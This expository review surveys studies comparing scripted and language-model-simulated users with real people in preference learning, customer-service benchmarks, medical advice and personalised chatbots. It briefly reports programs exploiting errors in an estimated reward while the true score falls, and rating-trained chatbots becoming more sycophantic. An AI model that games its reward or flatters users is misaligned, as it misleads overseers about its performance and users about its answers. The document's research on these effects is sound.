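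Researchers test AI assistants in a similar way. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how often it should ask for confirmation, and gives one to each simulated user. The user is a language model that must show its preference through the conversation without stating it. *TellOnce* uses three invented user profiles that list preferences, when they apply and their exceptions. Its method reduced violations of these preferences by 3 to 42 percentage points compared with the strongest competing method, but the evidence for this large practical claim comes from only those three profiles.

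### The early comparisons with people

A matched comparison keeps the system and tasks the same and changes only who plays the user. Some of the best-known comparisons come from reinforcement learning, where researchers can easily replace a scripted teacher with a person.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Hired contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and chose between pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. The researchers also used a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

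On the robot tasks, people had to give between about the same number of answers as the script and about twice as many to achieve the same result. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, the human teachers did significantly better than the script. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk.

On most of the Atari games, programs trained on people's answers did as well as, or slightly worse than, programs trained on the same number of scripted answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall arose because contractors made errors, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace. In Q*bert, the program trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the program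 they trained beat one trained on the game's score.

Each result with people comes from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers acted as the human teacher.

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar comparison on nine games, but this time the program first watched an expert play. Human and scripted teachers led to similar results in most games. Human teachers led to better results only in Beamrider, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

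Ibarz and colleagues attribute most of these failures to human teachers trying to guide the program towards good play. The teachers preferred clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The program got stuck repeating the same pointless actions instead of learning to explore. The researchers called these traps "reward pits". Similar guidance had helped in Enduro a year earlier, so it is hard to predict whether a teacher's hints will help or harm.

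Montezuma's Revenge is also very sensitive to wrong answers, and the human teacher penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish a teacher who picks the wrong clip by accident from one whose idea of good play differs from the score. They also tested the script with a set rate of errors. This can reproduce accidental mistakes, but it can't show how people's idea of good play differs from the score.

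Both studies measured success by the task's own reward, so whenever a person and the script disagreed, the person's judgment counted as the error. Yet someone who thinks that dying is bad play is not obviously wrong. The contractors also judged the clips by a goal the researchers had given them. These comparisons therefore show how well people communicate an assigned goal, not how well a system would serve people's own goals.

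### How people choose between clips

The scripted teachers in these studies assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2022. They proposed that people instead judge how far the behavior falls short of the best possible, which they call regret:

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

Here value means the most the system could earn from that point on. The formula applies when each action has a predictable result. In the study's delivery game, a van earns $50 for reaching its destination. It loses $1 for each square of ordinary road and another $1 if the square has a roadblock.

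Suppose two clips, with invented numbers, both begin where the van could still earn $40. In clip A, the van drives three squares away from its destination, which costs $3, and ends where it could earn $37. In clip B, it drives three squares closer and crosses a roadblock, which costs $4, and ends where it could earn $43. Clip A has the higher total reward, so a script based on total reward would choose it 73% of the time. But clip A's regret is 40 − (−3 + 37) = 6, compared with 40 − (−4 + 43) = 1 for clip B. A script based on regret would choose clip B 99% of the time, and most people would probably choose clip B too.

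Knox and colleagues taught people the game's payments, let them drive the van and then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Random guessing would give a prediction error of 0.69, equivalent to assigning people's actual answers a probability of 50%. The total reward rule had an error of 0.62, equivalent to about 54%, and the regret rule had an error of 0.57, equivalent to about 57%. Regret described people's choices better than total reward did, but left most of the variation in them unexplained.

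The choice of rule mattered most when there was little feedback. Both rules always led to nearly perfect driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret rule did so more often with about 18 to 90. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons specifically to help the total-reward rule, and without them that rule led to worse driving than random moves. A thermostat or household robot that learns from one family will probably get dozens of corrections rather than thousands, so a wrong feedback rule could seriously hurt its performance.

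With artificial preferences, regret had done better at every amount of data on 100 randomly generated maps. The test was circular, because each rule was used to learn from choices generated by that same rule, but the result agreed with the human data about which rule to use.

### Later comparisons

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared three learning methods with scripted and human teachers. The paper's own method, DPPO, learns from teachers' choices without first estimating a reward. The other two estimate the reward in the same way but use different algorithms, IQL and CQL, to learn from it. With human teachers, DPPO averaged 78.8 points on six simulated movement tasks, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2.

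With a scripted teacher, DPPO and the IQL version performed about as they had with people, but the CQL version did much worse. DPPO came first with both kinds of teacher, so a developer testing only with the scripted one would still have chosen DPPO, but would have badly underestimated how well the CQL version works with people. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat scripted and human preferences as interchangeable.

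More recent studies report fairly small differences on average. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one learning method on seven simulated tasks. The average score was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human teachers. All of that drop came from two tasks with a two-legged walking robot. On one of them, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, far more than it varied between training runs. On the other five tasks combined, scores were very slightly higher with human teachers.

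People's answers can differ from a script's without changing the result much. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of a program's behavior. Unlike the simulated teacher, they often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards. Some also hardly used certain ratings. Yet replacing simulated ratings with human ones changed the method's performance only slightly. The paper still warns that systems tested only on simulated feedback may fail with real people, whose feedback can be inconsistent and biased.

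In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true reward displayed above it to help them decide close cases. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behavior that earns a high reward can look clumsy or indirect. A script based on the reward would never make this choice, which a person living with the robot might well make every day.

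The human samples in these recent studies are small. One study had five participants and another had eight. In the third, four people with no background in robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks, and the other human answers came from an earlier dataset. These samples can show that people's answers differ from a script's, but a developer cannot use them to estimate how often this would happen among thousands of customers.

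### Where scripted users are useful

Scripted users are good at finding faults that appear only in certain conditions. Testing two preferences from each of 171 starting points, with up to three complaints per test, can take 1,026 complaints. No volunteer would make that many complaints, but with fewer tests Li and colleagues would probably not have found the 14 starting points where the first update backfired.

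Knowing the true reward can also reveal when a system has learned to exploit errors in the estimated reward. Ibarz and colleagues took reward estimates from successful training runs, stopped updating them and trained new programs on them. In three games, the programs learned to raise the estimated reward while the actual score fell. Anyone who could see only the estimate would have thought the programs were succeeding.

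Scripts are also much quicker than people. Testing B-Pref's two methods on four tasks, with ten runs of each, takes 80 training runs for a single kind of teacher. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per run, so at that rate the 80 runs would take 40 to 400 hours. But a single run is cheap. In 2017 they estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The time and money required are therefore a good reason not to use people for every comparison, but they don't justify leaving people out entirely.

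A system can perform better with people than with a flawless scripted user, so one that fails with the script may still work for people. People taught the Ant robot better than the script did, and the CQL version in An and colleagues' study did much better with people. When a system fails with a scripted user, a developer should check whether the system or the script's way of giving feedback caused the failure before rejecting the design.

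Researchers cannot script a user when nobody can write down what people want. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 human answers. They had no formula for a good backflip, so they could not have scripted a teacher, and they judged the result by watching it.

People did not judge a system by their own wishes in any of these comparisons. The results suggest that scripted users often predict fairly well how a system will learn a goal that people were told to pursue, though the predictions are occasionally far off for particular tasks or methods. Developers with a few volunteers could learn more about the delivery robot by first testing the 14 starting points where the first update backfired and counting how many people complain a second time.

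## Language models in the role of the user, compared with people on the same tasks

A scripted user can reject a place on a map or pick the better of two clips, but it can't hold a conversation. Developers therefore often use a language model to play the user when they test AI assistants for jobs such as booking flights. Several research teams have given the same tasks to people and compared the results.

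### A customer played by a language model

τ-bench, a widely used test released in 2024, measures how well AI agents handle customer service for an online shop and an airline. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, which all work the same way:

1. A language model receives written instructions for playing a customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.
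2. The customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent can't see the customer's instructions. It can look up and change orders in a database, and it has to follow the company's rules.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to get. The agent passes only if both are right.

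In τ-bench, the customer's goal is a predefined preference, written as conditions instead of weights. The benchmark tests how well an agent handles the way users explain what they want, an ability every adaptive system needs. Each conversation is independent, so τ-bench doesn't test whether the agent learns a customer's tastes over time.

### 451 people in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study from the comparison of six simulators in the first section. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks. Three people did each task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

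The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the user. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, passing up to 77.8%. A company that relied on that highest figure would expect the agent to fail about 22 customers in 100, compared with 36 in the tests with people. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions.

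The human figure may be slightly too favorable. The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person seemed to play the role and answer the survey with reasonable care. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. Careful participants are probably easier to serve than the average customer, so the true gap could be larger.

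### Calibration error and the User-Sim Index

An overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks with simulated users, but on 80% and 40% with people. If half the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 60% in both cases, even though the simulation overestimates success on easy tasks by 10 points and underestimates it on hard tasks by 10 points.

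Calibration error measures this. Researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty, find the gap in each group and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of tasks) × |success with simulated users − success with people|

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. Zhou and colleagues used five groups. When they compared batches of human participants with each other, the error was 8.1 points, so we shouldn't expect a simulator to do much better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1 points. The worst simulator, GPT-3.5-turbo, had an error of 33.9 points.

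The researchers also wanted to know how closely each simulator resembled people, so they created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100:

User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + (100 − calibration error)) / 6

D1 covers the customer's style, D2 how they give information, D3 how they ask for and express clarity, and D4 how they react when things go wrong. Eval measures how closely the language model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Each of the four behavior scores is an average over several habits, and the score for a habit depends on how often the simulator (M) and people (H) show it:

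similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, people used a polite word such as "please" in 15.3% of their messages, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used one in 49.0%. The similarity is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48.

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with other people, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.6.

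A simulator can resemble people and still predict the agent's success poorly. GPT-5.1 had one of the higher indexes, 73.5, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted success about as well as another group of people would, but its index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest of the 31 simulators. A developer who wants to forecast a success rate should choose a simulator by its calibration error, not its index.

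### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

People often typed fragments, and 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer replied with just a name and postcode when the agent asked, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote polished sentences, and the agent found the order immediately and finished in three turns.

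GPT-4o and people also reacted differently when something went wrong. In one task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person playing the customer refused to confirm the changes and twice replied that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and moved on to another request. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed course in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%. These figures are rough because they come from word lists, so a customer who writes that they want the red suitcase "instead" would count as changing course.

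A system that learns from complaints has less to learn from a simulated user that apologises for the system's mistakes. τ-bench can't show whether the same system would learn faster from people or misread their two-word replies.

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and that it had not, or had only partly, in a third of those that passed. They were therefore at least as likely to judge a conversation successful if it had failed the check as if it had passed.

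The check and the customer's judgment can both be wrong. The check accepts only one final state of the database, so an agent that solves the problem in another reasonable way fails. A customer sees only the conversation and may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card. The two can also disagree when the agent rightly declines a request that breaks company policy, because the agent usually passes the check but the customer doesn't get what they wanted.

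Language models are not a good substitute for customers' opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people did, and scored the agent 1.11 steps more human-like on a three-step scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed.

### Why a more human-like prompt made things worse

If simulated customers are too polite and too forthcoming, an obvious remedy is to change their instructions. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

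| Measure | People | Standard instructions | Human-like instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change course | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | | 18 points | 29 points |
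| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, as instructed. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before.

Part of the fall in the index comes from how the formula treats rare habits. The share of emotional messages fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but that cut the similarity for this habit from 100 to 70. The score for reactions to trouble, which includes this habit, accounts for about 4 of the 6.3 points the index lost. The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because it means the more human-like customer was worse at predicting the agent's success. The experiment used one model and 50 tasks, so it shows only that this particular set of instructions failed.

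### Different customers, different errors

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. To choose the tasks, they ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

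The agent's success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, close to the 45.2% with Americans, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

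Even a perfect simulator would produce some of this pattern. If the agent's true chance of success on a task is 20%, it will fail all five trial runs about a third of the time, so it probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. It is hard to know how much of the 15.1 points is due to the simulator without a comparison between people and other people, like the one that gave 8.1 points in the larger study.

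The differences between groups are more informative, because every group did tasks from the same set:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

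Chance could explain the differences in success between countries, but not the difference between the two American groups, even after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. That gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't show that dialect alone caused the gap.

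Changing the simulator's instructions tended to lower calibration error for some groups and raise it for others. Telling it to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using Kenyan names and Nairobi raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

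An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of a product could easily mistake this difference for an improvement in the product.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. Someone who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and underestimate how often customers misunderstand or leave things out.

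### Ordinary chats and bad assistants

Customer service is a narrow setting, and the participants were acting. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) instead started from logs of real chats with AI assistants. They used a language model to extract each user's goal from 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then gave the goals to 24 simulators. Another model then described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and responded to answers.

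The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behavior. They compared the share of real users in each group (P) with the share of simulated users (Q) by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The result is zero if the shares are identical. It grows if the simulator leaves out things that real users do or does things that they rarely do. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose simulator, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. Part of this gap may arise because the simulated users talked to a different assistant from those in the logs.

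These results rank simulators differently from the τ-bench study. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a User-Sim Index of only 61.7. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, came last of the 31 simulators on τ-bench but almost equalled Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. A model playing a customer must follow a detailed brief exactly, while one imitating a programmer's chat has more freedom, so a simulator that works for one product may be a poor choice for another. Mehri and colleagues also found that pairing two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than using either alone.

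Developers want simulated users mainly to test designs nobody has tried yet, so the simulations need to react sensibly to unfamiliar behavior. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 897 people shop for clothes with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread requests and searched poorly. Average frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

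Three simulators based on Google's Gemini models then shopped with both assistants. The first had only written instructions, which included quitting if it became too annoyed. According to Meshi and Goldman's summary, also titled *ConvApparel* (2026), its messages stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The second received three similar human conversations before each message, and the researchers had trained the third on human conversations. Although these conversations were all with the good assistant, both simulators expressed more frustration with the bad one and accepted fewer of its recommendations, as people had. When designs are being ranked, a simulator that responds contentedly to everything makes a bad assistant look nearly as good as a good one.

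A language model estimated the simulators' frustration by reading their messages. When the same model read the human conversations, its estimates of satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.165 with what the shoppers reported. Human readers did no better, at 0.155. The readers and the model agreed with each other far more, at 0.579, so agreement between outside judges does not show that they have judged a customer's feelings correctly.

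Meshi and colleagues also trained a program to tell real conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. Even a simple program that looked only at words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. The simulators may still be useful, since the customers played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also unlike people and still predicted success well.

### Profiles and the ranking of assistants

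In each τ-bench comparison, people used only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulated users rank different agents correctly. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. Participants chose a maths problem to get help with or a document to write, and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

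The researchers averaged each assistant's ratings separately for each of three levels of maths difficulty or three types of document. They then ranked the 27 resulting combinations in each task, once by people's average ratings and once by the simulation's. When the simulation had basic instructions, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing.

It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person it was playing. The most useful profile for maths covered only how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages and how they gave feedback. For writing, adding the person's background knowledge, writing style and document preferences helped. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, while a human one cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for writing.

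The profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation was meant to match. If a bad tutor left someone confused, the profile might record that the person struggled with a concept and kept asking for explanations. The simulated student would then struggle too, and the tutor would again get a low rating. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaked information. A developer with a new product also has no such conversations to build profiles from.

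Still, the gain suggests that the human-like prompt in the τ-bench study failed because it gave every customer the same list of human habits, whereas Dou and colleagues gave each simulated user the habits of one person. But as the profiles grew longer, the simulator followed each instruction about interaction less reliably.

Ranking assistants correctly on average also leaves a lot of individual variation unexplained. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% gave it different ratings, and 41.9% gave ratings more than one point apart.

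### Medical advice

People do especially badly compared with simulated users when they have to work out for themselves which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

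The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In a further test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 simulated conversations.

| Test | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
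| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used their normal sources, mostly web searches, were better at naming conditions than people who used the models, and about as good at choosing what to do.

The conversations went wrong at two points. In a sample of 30, 16 people gave only part of the necessary information in their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of all conversations, depending on the model. But only about a third of the conditions they suggested were relevant, and people were not good at picking out the right ones.

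The simulated patients reproduced little more than half of the drop in naming conditions, and none of the drop in choosing a course of action. Their results also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while people's answers varied. With GPT-4o as the adviser, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Ten scenarios are too few to measure these relationships precisely, but enough to rule out a close match.

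Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with a current chatbot, which might ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether people using them would benefit. Only repeating the study with people could answer that, since the 2024 models had already done well on the scenarios by themselves.

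### The limits of borrowed goals

A weakness of both the τ-bench and medical studies is that their participants were role-playing. The people playing patients in Bean and colleagues' study felt no pain or fear, and each received a flat £2.25, whereas Vernon Smith paid his participants more for doing better.

Role-play can make people look harder to serve than they are, because a participant may misread instructions about somebody else's keyboard, while a real customer is unlikely to be mistaken about what they want. Such misreadings may explain some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer. If so, the gap between simulated and real customers is smaller than it seems.

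Having no money at stake can also make people look easier to serve, because they have less reason to get angry or to check that the refund is correct. This may be one reason participants called so many failed conversations successful.

Other studies used goals closer to people's own. Meshi and colleagues assigned only the type of clothing and asked people to shop as if for themselves. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a follow-up dataset to *ConvApparel* that used the same approach. These shoppers had their own tastes, but they didn't have to pay for or wear what they chose. Dou and colleagues let participants choose their own problem or topic. The users in Mehri and colleagues' logs had goals entirely of their own, but the comparison covered their behavior, not their satisfaction.

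These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people communicate and judge an agent's work than about what they want. In one τ-bench task, the customer has to ask for the cheapest desk lamp available. A participant playing this customer can report whether the agent ordered that lamp, but not whether they would have been happier with a better one.

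## Personalised chatbots judged by the people they were fitted to

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of borrowed goals by fitting chatbots to individual people's recorded preferences and asking those same people to judge them. They then repeated the experiment with a simulated version of each person.

The recorded preferences came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which contains 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people, about 46 each. In 2023, participants described themselves, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated replies from various chatbots on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

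In September 2025, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned for the new experiment. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but their stated general preferences about AI behavior were fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written about it two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it when invited to.

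### Four chatbots for each person

Each participant compared four chatbots:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, without any further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The individually fitted model had similar training, but also learned a short code for each person, which it received along with every message.
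- The prompted model had no extra training. Its instructions described the person, either with basic facts such as age and gender or with a fuller profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data. Some participants got an 8B version and others a larger 70B one.

The pooled model's training method, direct preference optimisation, scores a reply by how much more probable the training has made it:

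score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

The training pushes the score of the reply a person preferred above the score of the one they liked less. The Bradley–Terry formula, which B-Pref also used for its noisy teachers, turns the difference in scores into a predicted choice. With β set to 0.5, as it was here, if training doubles the model's probability of producing the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the formula predicts that the person will choose the preferred reply 67% of the time.

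In the individually fitted model, each person's code is a weighted mix of ten patterns shared by all users, and training adjusts the weights. Half of the training objective uses the person's own code and half uses a generic code, so the model also learns what people have in common.

Participants had four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw four replies side by side under neutral labels such as "Model A", and picked the one they liked best. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

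### What people preferred

| Measure | Individually fitted | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen after the opening reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating compared with the generic model | +5.8 | +4.3 | | −3.6 |
| Weekly price compared with the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | | −$0.22 |
| Estimated chance of ranking above the generic model | 59% | 58% | | 43% |

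Training on people's ratings clearly helped, but fitting the model to the individual added little. The individually fitted model averaged only 1.46 points more than the pooled model on the 100-point scale. In the final rankings, its estimated probability of beating the pooled model was 51%, indistinguishable from chance.

Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. In about 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the others. A model that failed on its first reply lost about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues calculated the 1.46 figure by adjusting for the errors statistically. When they instead dropped the affected data, the gap was between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on how much they dropped.

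Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share many preferences about what makes a good reply. A person's message also reveals something about them, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn what people who ask that kind of question tend to like. It may be hard to learn one person's taste from about 46 ratings.

Describing the person in the instructions did worse than no personalisation. But the study used small models and simple prompts, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models. The result is therefore weak evidence about the memory features of current commercial chatbots.

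The measures of preference sometimes disagreed about a person's favorite model. In a given round, people's ratings and subscription prices gave the same favorite 72% of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behavior, such as which model they messaged first or how much they wrote to it, only about 30 to 39% of the time. A developer who treats engagement as a sign of preference would often pick the wrong favorite.

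### Longer answers and flattery

First replies from the pooled and individually fitted models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose the reply.

Adjusting for length reduced the individually fitted model's lead over the generic model from 5.8 rating points to 3.3, and the pooled model's lead from 4.3 to 2.5. The prompted model still trailed by 2.0 rating points, but its disadvantage in choices and rankings disappeared, so it seems to have lost mostly because it wrote less.

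Kirk and colleagues argue that the individually fitted model's remaining lead shows that personalisation helps beyond making the text longer. The evidence is mixed. At equal length, the individually fitted model's odds of being the favourite after the opening reply were 14% higher than the generic model's, compared with 2% higher for the pooled model. In the final rankings, though, both models' odds of coming first were 19% higher than the generic model's. Adjusting for length is also debatable, because some people may want longer answers, and people may talk longer with a model they already like.

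The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two models trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers.

People gave higher ratings to replies that were more specific, sycophantic or friendly. For replies of equal length, each extra point for specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for friendliness. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models' scores on each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for friendliness. Specificity therefore probably mattered more than sycophancy, but these are only correlations, since nobody tested whether making the same reply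 more sycophantic changed its rating.

The experiment took 52 minutes on average, so it can't show whether people would be better off with the chatbot they preferred. Training on such quick judgments can make a chatbot more flattering, which has caused problems in a released product.

### The simulated doubles

GPT-4o simulated each participant based on their demographic details, their description of their values and their wishes for how an AI should behave. In a reading test, the simulated participant read the four conversations the real person had held and ranked the chatbots. In a chatting test, it held its own four conversations on the same theme before ranking the chatbots.

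On average, the doubles' judgments looked very accurate. Kirk and colleagues used the rankings to estimate each model's chance of coming first. Based on people's rankings, the chances were 31% for the individually fitted model, 30% for the pooled model, 22% for the generic model and 17% for the prompted one. The estimates based on the doubles' rankings correlated with these at 0.99 in the reading test and 0.98 in the chatting test.

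However, a correlation over four models is weak evidence. Suppose a simulator gave both models trained on ratings one score and both of the others a lower one. Its correlation with the human figures above would still be 0.95.

The chatting test put all four models in the right order, but the reading test put the pooled model first. That error would matter little to a developer, since people barely distinguished the top two models. The error was more serious in a third version, in which the doubles started from the real person's opening message. The correlation was 0.95, but the prompted model ranked above the generic one. A developer relying on this test would have wrongly concluded that describing users in the instructions improved the model.

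### How well a double predicts its own person

To check how well each double matched its own person, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a person ranks four chatbots A, B, C, D and their double ranks them B, A, C, D. Four chatbots make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree only on whether A is better than B:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

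Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings a tau of −1, while random guessing averages 0.

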